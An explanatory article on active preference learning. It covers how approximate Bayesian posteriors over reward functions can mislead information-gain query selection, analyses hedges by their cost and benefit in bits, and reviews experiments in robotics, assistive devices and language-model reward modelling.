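# Protecting active preference queries against errors in the approximate posterior

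## Choosing preference questions with an approximate posterior

Active preference learning estimates what a person wants by asking them to compare options. The system shows the person two options, the person says which is better, and the system uses the answer to revise its estimate of the person's tastes and to choose the next pair. Researchers use it when nobody can write the goal down directly. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. People differ on how fast it should move and how far it should stay from obstacles, and few could put numbers on these preferences, but anyone can watch two motions and choose between them. Developers of language models collect the same kind of answer by showing people two replies to a prompt.

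Each answer to such a preference query (a question, for short) carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of questions matters. The usual method chooses them using a probability distribution over the reward functions the person might have. For all but the simplest models, this distribution has to be approximated. A bad approximation leads the system to ask bad questions, and the answers may not improve the approximation.

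### The answer model and the exact posterior

Suppose the robot's reward for a motion $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features, $R(\xi) = \omega^\top \Phi(\xi)$. The features $\Phi$ measure things like speed and distance from obstacles, and the weights $\omega$ are what the robot has to learn. To learn them from comparisons it needs a model of how people answer. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under it, a person with weights $\omega$ prefers option $a$ to option $b$ with probability

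$$P(a \succ b \mid \omega) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R(a) - R(b))}}.$$

A person choosing between two options with equal rewards is equally likely to pick either, but almost always picks the better one when the gap in reward is wide. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly choices become more certain as the gap grows. In the simulations in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), the simulated person picked the worse option roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the time with a $\beta$ of 7.

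The rest is Bayes' rule. The system starts from a prior $p(\omega)$. After an answer $y$ to a question $Q$, it multiplies the probability of each candidate $\omega$ by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way:

$$p(\omega \mid Q, y) \propto P(y \mid Q, \omega)\, p(\omega).$$

Carried through all the answers so far, this gives the exact posterior.

### Scoring a question

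The expected information gain of a question is the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward, in bits, that its answer would bring. One can write it as a difference of two entropies:

$$I(\omega; y \mid Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(y \mid Q, \omega)\big].$$

$H(y \mid Q)$ is the entropy of the predicted answer after averaging the prediction over the posterior. The subtracted term is the entropy that would remain if we knew the reward, also averaged over the posterior. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, pointed out that this form uses the same posterior for every candidate question, while computing the drop in posterior entropy directly would require a new posterior for every question and possible answer. They named the rule Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because the score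 is high when plausible reward functions each predict the answer confidently but contradict one another.

The subtracted term lowers the score of questions whose answers would be random. If the robot knows only that the person's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second, asking them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, but no one can tell those speeds apart. The answer is therefore random whatever the person prefers, so both entropies are close to one bit and the gain is close to zero. The gain is nearly one bit for a pair where half the candidate rewards predict a certain "a" and the other half a certain "b".

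In practice the averages come from samples. Given $M$ reward functions $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_M$ drawn from the posterior, the estimate is

$$\hat I(Q) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{y} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid Q, \omega_m) \log_2 \frac{P(y \mid Q, \omega_m)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m'} P(y \mid Q, \omega_{m'})}.$$

If one posterior sample gives option $a$ a 90 per cent chance and another gives it a 10 per cent chance, the averaged prediction is 50 per cent, which has an entropy of one bit. Each sample's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the estimated information gain is 0.53 bits. If both samples give 90 per cent, the gain is zero. Plain information-gain selection always asks the question with the highest estimated gain under whatever posterior the system has.

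### What stands in for the exact posterior

With a linear reward and a handful of features, random-walk sampling (Markov chain Monte Carlo) can get as close to the exact posterior as computing time allows. Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 samples this way. But approximations appear even in simple problems. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) uses Bayesian logistic regression, one of the simplest models for comparisons, yet the probability of an answer, averaged over the posterior, has no closed form. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people to make 40 comparisons each between game controller vibrations. The vibrations varied in only four parameters, but the study still approximated the posterior with a Gaussian.

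Neural reward models make matters much worse. A Gaussian over all the weights needs a covariance matrix whose size grows with the square of their number, and the exact posterior may have many separate peaks that no single Gaussian can cover. Random-walk sampling is too slow: when Zhou and Biyik confined it to the last layer of a small network, it still took 520 steps after every answer. So people use an approximate posterior, usually one of these:

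- The Laplace approximation starts from one trained model and puts a Gaussian around its parameters. The curvature of the log posterior at that point sets the width, so a sharp peak gives a narrow Gaussian. With language models it often covers only the last layer. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) that layer is a reward head of about 512 parameters on a frozen model.
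- Variational inference fixes a simple family of distributions in advance, most often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches the family for the member closest to the exact posterior.
- An ensemble is several networks trained on the same answers from different random starts. The posterior shrinks to a handful of points, and disagreement among them stands in for uncertainty. To save cost, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains only small reward heads on one frozen language model and takes the standard deviation of their scores.
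- Dropout trains one network while switching off random units, and goes on switching them off at prediction time. Each random pattern counts as one posterior sample.
- Kalman filtering in a subspace, the method Zhou and Biyik propose, lets the weights vary only along a few directions (200 in most of their experiments) around a trained solution. It tracks a Gaussian over those directions and updates it once per answer, using a linearised Bradley-Terry model.

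These methods have no settled ranking. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared head ensembles, ensembles of low-rank adapters (small trainable add-ons to a large model), dropout and a Laplace-style linear head on language-model reward models. No method was consistently best, and the ranking changed with model size, training data and the starting model. The benefit of larger models diminished as size increased, which the study attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

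In the Laplace formula, each past comparison adds to the precision with a weight that depends on how uncertain its answer was. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping these weights to reduce the computation each update needs, but this distorts the posterior. The weights never exceed a quarter, so without them every comparison counts at least four times as much as it should. Rescaling the final intervals can correct the part of this error that is the same for every comparison, but not the part that varies between them.

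### Ways for the approximation to be wrong

An approximate posterior is too narrow when it shows less uncertainty than the exact one, and too wide when it shows more. The same approximation can be too narrow for some inputs and too wide for others. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) trained networks on two well-separated clusters of data and compared the approximations with near-exact references. Variational inference and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters, but they were somewhat underconfident at the clusters.

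For networks with one hidden layer, better training would not fix this. Foong and colleagues proved that with independent Gaussian weights, along certain lines, the variance at a point between two others cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those two points. With dropout that leaves the inputs intact, it cannot exceed the larger of the two. So if the variance is low at both ends, it must also be low in between. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, but in the experiments they mostly showed the same fault.

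The approximation may also be centered in the wrong place. If the posterior has several peaks, each corresponding to a different explanation of the answers, a Gaussian around one peak leaves out the other explanations, even if it fits that peak well.

A less obvious error concerns overlap between questions. The exact posterior captures how much the answer to one question would settle another. An approximation can get the uncertainty about each question right and still miss that two questions are nearly the same. Dropout has a related defect. Foong and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that duplicating the data does not change its predictions, so repeating a question may not reduce the model's uncertainty.

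### How a wrong posterior protects itself

In ordinary statistics, more data tends to wash out a bad approximation. Here the approximation picks the data.

Suppose every slow motion the robot has shown so far also kept well clear of obstacles, and the person preferred the slow ones. The person may like slowness, or they may like clearance. Comparing a slow motion close to the obstacles with a fast one far from them would separate these explanations. If the slowness explanation gives the slow option a 90 per cent chance of being chosen and the clearance explanation gives it 10 per cent, this question scores 0.53 bits under an exact posterior split evenly between them, as computed above. But suppose the posterior is approximated by an ensemble of five networks that have all learned the slowness explanation. Every network predicts 90 per cent, so the question scores zero and the system asks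 a different one, perhaps comparing a slow motion with a slower one. If the slower motion also has more clearance, the answer can again fit both explanations while making the ensemble more confident in slowness.

An error of this sort lasts because it lowers the score of exactly those questions that would expose it. Excess width is usually more forgiving. It raises the score of questions that have little to teach, the system asks them, and the answers shrink the excess at the price of some wasted effort. (This fails if the approximation does not shrink when it should, as with dropout.)

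Foong and colleagues observed the loop on a data set of simulated readings from a naval propulsion plant. Each method began with 5 labelled points out of 11,934 and chose 50 more, always taking the point with the highest predicted variance. The table gives the error on held-out data, scaled so that always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. The exact inference results are for the infinitely wide version of the network.

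| Inference | 1 hidden layer, chosen | 1 hidden layer, random | 4 hidden layers, chosen | 4 hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Variational | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing which points to label cut the error to a third with exact inference. But with variational inference in the shallow network, the model did hardly better than guessing the average after 50 chosen labels, while 50 random ones would have done well. The data fall into clusters, and the variational method chose no points from many of them, including all the clusters nearest the centre, where it was overconfident. In the deepest networks, choosing points neither helped nor hurt.

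This experiment uses regression rather than preference learning, although when the noise is the same everywhere, the point with the highest variance also has the highest information gain. More importantly, Foong and colleagues chose this data set because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the result establishes the mechanism but is little evidence of how common the failure is.

The same problem has appeared in other fields. Ratcliff (2026), in *Accelerating Quantum Materials Characterization*, simulated a neutron spectrometer that chooses its own measurements to decide between rival physical models. When early data favored a wrong model, the planner kept measuring bright regions that refined that model's parameter estimates and put off the faint regions that would have favored a rival. In work on language models, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active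 Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, report that an earlier attempt did no better than random questions, which they blame on biased approximate inference and redundant picks within a batch.

### Two faults that look similar

Errors in the answer model are a separate problem from errors in approximating the posterior. If the person does not answer as Bradley-Terry predicts, or if $\beta$ is off, even the exact posterior is misleading because it is computed from a false assumption. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the human.

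The other fault is using too few samples to estimate the gain. With $M = 1$, the estimate is zero for every question. With a few samples, it is still too low on average, because entropy is concave and the entropy of a noisy average is therefore lower, on average, than the entropy of the true average. Drawing more samples fixes this but does not correct a wrong posterior. The two faults are hard to separate in ensembles because each additional sample requires training another network. Zhou and Biyik gave their ensemble 5 networks and the other methods 100 samples each. When they reran every method with 5, their own method still did better, so sample count did not fully explain its advantage.

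Errors in calculating the score are rarely the problem. For Gaussian-process models, Houlsby and colleagues replaced a difficult integral with a simple formula whose error is at most 0.27 per cent. The posterior used in the formula can have a much larger error.

### Thompson sampling, regret and hedges

Much of the theory of bad posteriors comes from a neighbouring problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and collects its reward. Regret is the total reward lost by not having chosen the best option every time. If $\mu^*$ is the best option's average reward and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the option chosen in round $t$, then after $T$ rounds

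$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

A learner that converges on the best option has sub-linear regret, meaning its average loss per round falls towards zero. With linear regret, the learner keeps incurring loss at a steady rate.

In Thompson sampling, a popular strategy for this problem, the learner draws one reward function from its posterior and acts as if it were true. The spread of the posterior makes the learner try different options, so an error in the spread directly affects which options it tries. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, showed that even a small constant error in the posterior can cause linear regret by making the learner explore too little or too much.

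How the error is measured also matters. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of mismatch between two distributions, depends on which distribution comes first. According to *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022), regret can still grow linearly when the divergence is small in only one direction, but sub-linear regret is achievable when both directions are controlled. These failures are worst cases and do not imply failure on average. They apply only loosely to preference questions, because a system that is only asking loses no reward by showing someone a poor option, but exploration still depends on the posterior's spread.

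A hedge is a change to the selection rule meant to limit the damage from errors in the approximate posterior. The four main kinds are asking some questions at random regardless of their scores, requiring questions to differ from one another, widening the posterior before computing the scores, and adding an optimistic bonus to options whose value is uncertain.

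## Measuring what a hedge costs and what it protects

A hedge gives up some information when the approximate posterior is sound, in exchange for protection when it isn't. In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe (1960) described the same trade for rules that discard suspicious measurements, and compared such a rule to a householder's fire insurance. The buyer wants to know the premium, how much protection the policy gives in a fire, and how likely a fire is. Anscombe defined the premium as the percentage by which the rule raises an estimate's variance when every measurement is good, and the protection as how much it lowers the error when some are bad.

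For preference queries, a hedge's premium and protection can both be measured in bits of expected information gain. The premium is how many bits the hedge gives up when the approximate posterior is right, and the protection is how many it adds when the posterior is wrong.

### Cost, benefit and break-even

Write $p$ for the exact posterior, $q$ for the approximate one, and $I_p(Q)$ for the expected information gain of question $Q$ computed under $p$. Let $Q_q$ be the question that plain selection picks when it works from $q$, and $H_q$ the question that the hedge picks from the same $q$. The cost when right compares the two rules when the approximation is accurate, so that $q = p$:

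$$C = I_p(Q_p) - \mathbb{E}\big[I_p(H_p)\big].$$

The average is there because some hedges choose at random. The benefit when wrong compares the same rules for an inaccurate $q$, with the sign reversed:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\big[I_p(H_q)\big] - I_p(Q_q).$$

$C$ cannot be negative, because $Q_p$ has the highest gain under $p$ by definition. $B$ can be negative, because a wrong posterior sometimes picks a good question and the hedge may replace it with a worse one.

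If the approximation is wrong with probability $\pi$, the hedge gains $\pi B - (1-\pi)C$ bits per question on average. For a positive $B$, this is above zero when $\pi$ exceeds the break-even probability

$$\pi^* = \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

A hedge that loses 0.02 bits when the approximate posterior is accurate and gains 0.18 bits when it is wrong breaks even if the posterior has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If $B$, the gain when the posterior is wrong, is zero or negative, the hedge never brings a net gain.

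Estimating $\pi$ is a problem of its own, but a rough idea of it may be enough. Anscombe remarked that householders don't bother much about the chance of a fire if the premium seems moderate and the protection good. With the numbers above, a designer only has to judge whether the approximation fails more than one time in ten. (That is a judgement about the long run, since the designer picks the hedge before seeing any particular posterior.)

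Anscombe also complained that statisticians had judged rejection rules by how often they rejected something. Judging a hedge by how many questions it changes would be a similar mistake, because a hedge can change many questions and still lose almost no gain if each replacement has nearly the same gain as the original.

Both formulas compute the gain under $p$, although the system only has $q$. If the gain were computed under $q$, no hedge could beat plain selection, because plain selection picks $Q_q$, which is by definition the question with the highest gain under $q$. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) shows a version of this problem in which the measurement model is wrong, rather than the posterior. In 10,000 simulated experiments, the analysis assumed Gaussian noise, but the actual noise had heavier tails. Judged by its own assumptions,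 standard Bayesian updating seemed to gain more information than a robust alternative that gives the data less weight. But its estimates were worse, with a root-mean-square error of 0.68 against 0.46.

### An example with two weights

Suppose the robot's reward has only two unknown weights, one on speed and one on clearance from obstacles. Under the exact posterior, the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances of 4 for speed and 1 for clearance. The robot can ask two questions. The speed question compares two motions that differ only by one unit of speed, and the clearance question compares two that differ only by one unit of clearance. The gap in reward between the two motions therefore equals the weight on the feature that differs.

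A yes-or-no answer makes the arithmetic messy, but near indifference it behaves much like a Gaussian measurement of the gap. Set $\beta = 1$ and call the gap $z$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the first motion with probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = 0$ this probability is one half and its slope is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z)) = 1/4$. If $y$ is 1 when the person picks the first motion and 0 otherwise, then roughly

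$$y \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{4} + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 1/4, like a fair coin flip. Subtracting one half and multiplying by 4 gives $z$ plus noise of variance $16 \times \tfrac14 = 4$. So one answer is worth about as much as reading the gap off an instrument with noise variance 4. Statisticians put this in terms of Fisher information, which measures how sharply an observation pins down a quantity. It is 1/4 for a logistic answer at indifference, and one over the noise variance for a Gaussian measurement. The Kalman filter of Zhou and Biyik uses the same slope.

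A measurement with noise variance 4 shrinks a variance of $v$ to $4v/(v+4)$. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the gain in bits is

$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{v}{4v/(v+4)} = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{v}{4}\right).$$

*Some Properties of Expected Information Gain* (2026) derives the general form for any number of measurements. Since the gain rises with $v$, plain selection chooses the query about the weight with the larger variance. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point for Gaussian reward models in general.

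Now suppose the approximate posterior is too narrow for speed, with a variance of 0.5 instead of 4, and correct for clearance.

| | Speed | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact variance | 4 | 1 |
| Gain under the exact posterior (bits) | 0.500 | 0.161 |
| Variance in the faulty approximation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gain under the faulty approximation (bits) | 0.085 | 0.161 |

Plain selection chooses the question about speed with the exact posterior, gaining 0.500 bits, but chooses the question about clearance with the faulty posterior, gaining 0.161 bits. A hedge could recover at most the difference, 0.339 bits, on this query.

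The clearance question's predicted and actual information gains were both 0.161 bits. Comparing predicted with actual gains on the questions the system asks would therefore not reveal the error, which is in the score of the question it didn't ask.

The Gaussian shortcut exaggerates the gain when the variance is large. A person facing a wide gap almost always picks the better motion, so the robot learns little from the answer about how wide the gap is. Once $v$ passes 12, the formula exceeds one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry. Integrating the Bradley-Terry model numerically gives 0.33 bits for speed and 0.14 for clearance. The shortcut overstates both gains, but the speed question is still more than twice as informative.

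### Labels, log-likelihood and regret

Few studies can report bits under the exact posterior, so they use other measures. One is the number of labels (answers, in this case) that a method needs to reach a given accuracy, which matters directly to a designer who pays for every answer. But the comparison depends on the target. One method may be ahead at 80 per cent accuracy and behind at 95, and a method that never reaches the target has no number to report. Barbano (2019), in *Investigating Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Active Learning*, avoided picking a target by measuring the area between two learning curves, which plot performance against the number of labels. Barbano argued that letting networks choose their own data reveals more about the quality of their posteriors than scoring them once on a fixed training set. However, an early lead and a late one can produce the same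 area.

Held-out log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to answers it has not trained on. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so it reflects calibration as well as accuracy. With base-2 logarithms it is also measured in bits, but these are bits about answers, not about the reward. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the posterior is exact, the expected improvement in log-likelihood on a future question equals the information that today's answer carries about the future answer. This is at most the information that today's answer carries about the reward, and it may be much less.

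Their extreme case is a model of an unknown curve in which nearby points are correlated and distant ones are practically independent. Someone who wants to know the curve between 0 and 1 takes $M$ measurements at the points $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. The noise variance equals the prior variance, so each measurement brings about half a bit, and the total grows without limit as $M$ grows. The information about the curve between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero. Something similar happened when Bickford Smith and colleagues ran BALD on a simulated classification task. The larger the pool of candidate points, the worse its accuracy became, because larger pools contained more remote points for it to pick. (The posterior in that experiment was approximate, so the choice of what to measure may not be the only cause.)

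Better predictions do not guarantee better decisions either. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, the methods differed markedly in log-likelihood, but control policies trained on the resulting reward models performed about equally well. The training method may partly explain this, since Zhou and Biyik say the reward has little effect on it when the data consist only of expert demonstrations.

Likewise, an answer can provide bits about the reward without improving the robot's decisions. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many different weights can lead to the same behaviour, so answers that distinguish between those weights are wasted. In the two-weight example, if every motion available in the robot's eventual job has the same speed, the 0.500 bits about speed are worthless, and the question chosen using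 the faulty approximation was the better one.

Ellis and colleagues propose choosing questions to improve the measure by which the reward will be judged. They tested this on a simulated reward with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the setting where the reward would be used. Questions chosen this way did better than those chosen by information gain, both on log-likelihood and on a measure of how the reward ranks trajectories. But on a task about writing quality, the questions chosen to improve log-likelihood did better on the ranking measure than the questions chosen to improve ranking.

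Regret, as defined earlier, increases each time the learner tries a poor option. A learner that minimises regret will therefore avoid options it estimates to be poor, even when comparisons with them would be very informative. At the extreme, comparing the best option with itself adds no regret but teaches the learner nothing, because the answer is a coin flip.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved that this conflict is general. Cumulative regret adds up the reward lost in every round, while simple regret counts only the reward lost by the final recommendation. Cumulative regret suits a trial of treatments for a severe disease, because a bad choice harms the patients in the trial. Simple regret suits a cosmetics company testing formulas for a cream before it sells one. The paper shows that, with three or more options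 and success-or-failure rewards, a smaller guaranteed cumulative regret forces a larger simple regret for at least one ordering of the options. When cumulative regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate, simple regret falls no faster than a power of the number of rounds. Trying every option equally often makes simple regret fall exponentially.

This result holds in the long run, but Bubeck and colleagues also found that for small and moderate numbers of rounds, strategies designed for low cumulative regret can make the better final recommendation. A preference learner with a budget of 40 or 60 questions may well be in that range, so neither high nor low regret in a bandit study establishes how many bits a hedge would lose.

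### Limits of the measure

$C$ and $B$ each apply to a single question. Choosing each observation for its immediate gain is a classical strategy in experimental design, as *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) notes, and Ellis and colleagues call planning a whole series of questions intractable. But the loss over a series is not the sum of the losses on single questions. In the two-weight example, the faulty system asks about clearance four times before its two variances are equal, and learns 0.50 bits in total. With the exact posterior it would have learned 1.16 bits. The shortfall of 0.66 bits is about half of four times the single-question loss of 0.339 bits.

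The loss on the first question is 0.339 bits, but the shortfall after twenty questions depends on whether the error recurs. If the system updates its variances correctly after each answer, it eventually asks about speed, and the shortfall falls to 0.06 bits. If the approximation makes the speed variance eight times too small after every answer, the shortfall is 0.62 bits.

The measure also assumes that the system makes full use of the answer. $I_p(Q)$ is the information available from an exact update, and an approximate update may lose some of it. So even when a hedge leads to a better question, the posterior may not improve.

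Researchers can compute $p$ only in small or simulated problems, such as Gaussian models or rewards with a few weights. Even then, $p$ inherits any error in the assumed reward or answer model. David MacKay's 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* raised this concern about information-based criteria in general, noting that they assume the truth is among the hypotheses considered and that this could be their biggest flaw. If the person's real reward depends on a feature that the model leaves out, $p$ leaves it out too, and neither $C$ nor $B$ measures the resulting loss.

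## How much information-gain selection beats random questions

The simplest hedge replaces some of the chosen questions with random ones. Its cost when right depends on how much better the chosen questions are. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions is random, and $\bar I_p$ is the average gain of a question in the pool under the exact posterior, the hedge costs

$$C = \varepsilon\,\big(I_p(Q_p) - \bar I_p\big)$$

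bits per question. In the two-weight example, the speed question brings 0.500 bits and the clearance question 0.161, so a random pick between them brings 0.331 on average. Making one question in ten random would cost 0.017 bits per question. If random questions do nearly as well as chosen ones, the hedge is almost free.

Experiments compare chosen questions with random ones using the system's own posterior, which may be inaccurate. With the faulty posterior in the example, plain selection asks about clearance and gains 0.161 bits, about half of what a random question would bring. So when a study finds no advantage for chosen questions, the pool may have held questions of about equal value, or the posterior may have led to poor choices. Correcting the posterior would give chosen questions a clear advantage only in the second case.

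### Five posteriors on the same robot tasks

Zhou and Biyik tested five posteriors on 12 data sets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour that includes simulated walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen and navigation through mazes. Each learner began with 8 answered comparisons, then put 60 more to a simulated person, one at a time, from a pool of 150,000 pairs of short clips. They ran each posterior with both information-gain selection and random questions, using 12 random seeds per task. They measured performance by the normalised area under the curve of held-out log-likelihood, which depends on how early a learner improves as well as how well it finishes.

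In the table, the last two columns give scores relative to the Kalman filter with chosen questions. Those for random questions follow by subtraction.

| Posterior | Gain from choosing | p-value | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace Kalman filter | +0.01 | 0.077 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo, last layer | +0.03 | <0.001 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Ensemble of 5 | +0.12 | <0.001 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
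| Laplace | +0.04 | 0.011 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.25 | −0.23 |

Choosing questions by information gain helped the ensemble most and did not help dropout at all. Zhou and Biyik conclude that their proposed method, the Kalman filter, did no better with chosen questions than with random ones. But even with random questions, it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen questions, so on these tasks a better posterior improved scores more than better questions did.

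Some of the Kalman filter's lead existed before it selected any queries. It often predicted much better than the other methods right after the 8 warm-up answers, perhaps because the others had overfitted them, as Zhou and Biyik suggest. Ensemble size also mattered. In a smaller test with three seeds, going from 5 networks to 100 raised the ensemble's final log-likelihood from −0.52 to −0.31. The Kalman filter reached −0.22 with 5 samples and −0.26 with 100.

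The two best posteriors gained only 0.01 and 0.03 from selecting questions by information gain, so a good posterior does not guarantee a large advantage over random questions. These learners may have had little left to gain, since they did well with either kind of question. How much a designer loses by asking random questions therefore depends heavily on the posterior. If the loss is proportional to the share of random questions, the ensemble would lose about 0.012 and the Kalman filter about 0.001 when one question in ten is random.

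The advantage also depended on the scoring rule. Zhou and Biyik tried two common alternatives to information gain. One picks the question whose predicted answer varies most across posterior samples, and the other picks the question whose averaged prediction has the highest entropy. With either rule, neither the Kalman filter nor the last-layer sampler beat random questions. The entropy rule omits the subtracted term in the information-gain formula, so it can choose pairs that the person would answer at random.

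When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated person with preference labels from a crowd of real people, no method did better with the questions it chose than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. They suspect that the labels mixed the tastes of different people. A single reward function cannot represent such a mixture, so this failure may come from the model of the answers rather than from the approximate posterior.

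They also ran three tasks from V-D4RL, the image-based version of the benchmark. The Kalman filter performed about as well as the ensemble, while dropout did worse. The advantage of chosen questions over random ones varied by task, although the Kalman filter did better with chosen questions in aggregate. These learners started with 150 answered comparisons instead of 8 and ran with only five seeds.

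Zhou and Biyik measured the calibration of the uncertainty estimates on one walking task with three seeds. The Kalman filter had the lowest expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins (ten here) and compares the average predicted probability in each bin with how often the event happened. The ensemble with chosen questions had the best Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual answer, and the Kalman filter came second. Both measures depend only on the averaged prediction, while information-gain selection depends on how much the posterior samples disagree. Two samples that predict 90 and 10 per cent get the same scores as two that both predict 50, but only the first pair gives any estimated gain.

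### Fewer trials for an assistive device, up to a point

Questions take longer when a person has to try each option physically. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) studies assistive devices such as exoskeletons and budgets two minutes of use for each comparison. The learner has to estimate both how the device's settings affect measurable outcomes, such as the energy a person uses, and how much the person values each outcome. It scores each question using predicted outcomes, because the outcomes of a new setting are unknown in advance. For the reward, it uses a Laplace approximation over 256 weights and draws 512 samples.

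In simulations with 30 users and eight outcomes, the learner needed 958 random questions to reduce its error on held-out pairs to 10 per cent. With questions chosen by information gain, it needed 563, which is 41 per cent fewer and cuts about 13 hours of testing. With Boundary Lookahead, a rule that Park and Collins designed, it needed 413. This rule picks the question whose answer is expected to do most to settle a set of other comparisons that are still uncertain.

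Information gain needed fewer questions than random selection when there were few outcomes, but more at the highest number tested. Park and Collins explain that with many outcomes, large parts of the space contain little data. Posterior samples extrapolate differently there, and the rule favours questions on which they disagree. Bickford Smith and colleagues saw a similar tendency to select remote points. Even with eight outcomes, information gain did worse than random questions on the easiest held-out pairs, those with the widest gaps in reward.

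Errors in the reward posterior may not fully explain the reversal. Random questions spread over the device's settings, so the learner modelled how settings affect outcomes more accurately than it did with information-gain selection. A poor prediction of the outcome can make a question less useful even if the reward posterior scored it correctly. The counts for difficult cases are also less certain, because Park and Collins extrapolated the learning curve of any run that had not reached 10 per cent error after 1,000 questions. In the main comparison, they drew the simulated users' rewards from the same family of smooth functions that the learner assumed, which probably made those rewards easier to infer than real people's would be.

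When the simulation became noisier, every method needed more questions, but choosing them by information gain saved a larger proportion relative to random selection. One would expect this from a score that subtracts the entropy due to random answers.

### Exploration and online training in language models

Google DeepMind researchers report much larger savings for language models, but not all of the savings come from choosing questions. The earlier of two studies, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024), kept Gemini Nano fixed and trained only a reward model. For each prompt, Nano generated 100 replies, a selection rule picked two, and a simulator built on the larger Gemini Pro chose between them. To measure progress, the researchers had the reward model pick the best of 100 replies to each new prompt and counted how often the simulator preferred that pick to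 an ordinary Nano reply.

One rule, which they call infomax, used an ensemble of ten small networks and picked the pair whose predicted choice probability varied most between them. This is close to information-gain selection. If the predicted probability has mean $\bar p$ and a small variance $v$, the gain is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{v}{2 \ln 2 \;\bar p (1-\bar p)} \text{ bits.}$$

For predictions of 90 and 10 per cent, the variance is 0.16 and the formula gives 0.46 bits, not far from the exact 0.53. The two rules therefore rank pairs with similar average predictions in much the same order. The variance rule undervalues pairs whose average prediction is far from one half.

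Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which draws two reward functions from the ensemble and shows the person the reply that each ranks highest (drawing again if they agree). Double Thompson sampling needed roughly 3,000 questions to match the performance of 30,000 questions with randomly sampled replies. Online training of the language model cannot explain this reduction, since Nano never changed. But the reduction is for double Thompson sampling, so we can infer little from it about what infomax would have achieved.

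The later study trained the language model as well. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their full system matched an offline system that had used 200,000. They compared four training schemes:

| Scheme | Model that writes the replies | Pair shown | Reward model |
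|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random replies | One linear head |
| Periodic | A model retrained every 25,600 choices | Two random replies | One linear head |
| Online | The current model, updated every 64 choices | Two random replies out of 16 | One linear head |
| Information-directed | The current model, updated every 64 choices | The pair out of 16 with the highest variance | A main head and an ensemble of 100 |

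The tenfold saving compares the first row with the last, so it combines the effects of online training and of choosing questions. Only the difference between the last two rows reflects the choice of questions. Asghari and colleagues report that the periodic and online schemes did much better than the offline one, and that the information-directed scheme did better still. They credit both online learning and exploration with large gains, but give the tenfold figure only for the two combined. Their projected thousandfold saving at a million choices is also for the combination, and it extrapolates fitted curves well beyond the data.

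Even the last two rows differ in more than how the questions were chosen. The information-directed scheme used a larger main reward head, although Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head did not help the other schemes. The pairs shown to the simulator also trained the language model directly, so a pair with very different replies could help for reasons unrelated to learning the reward.

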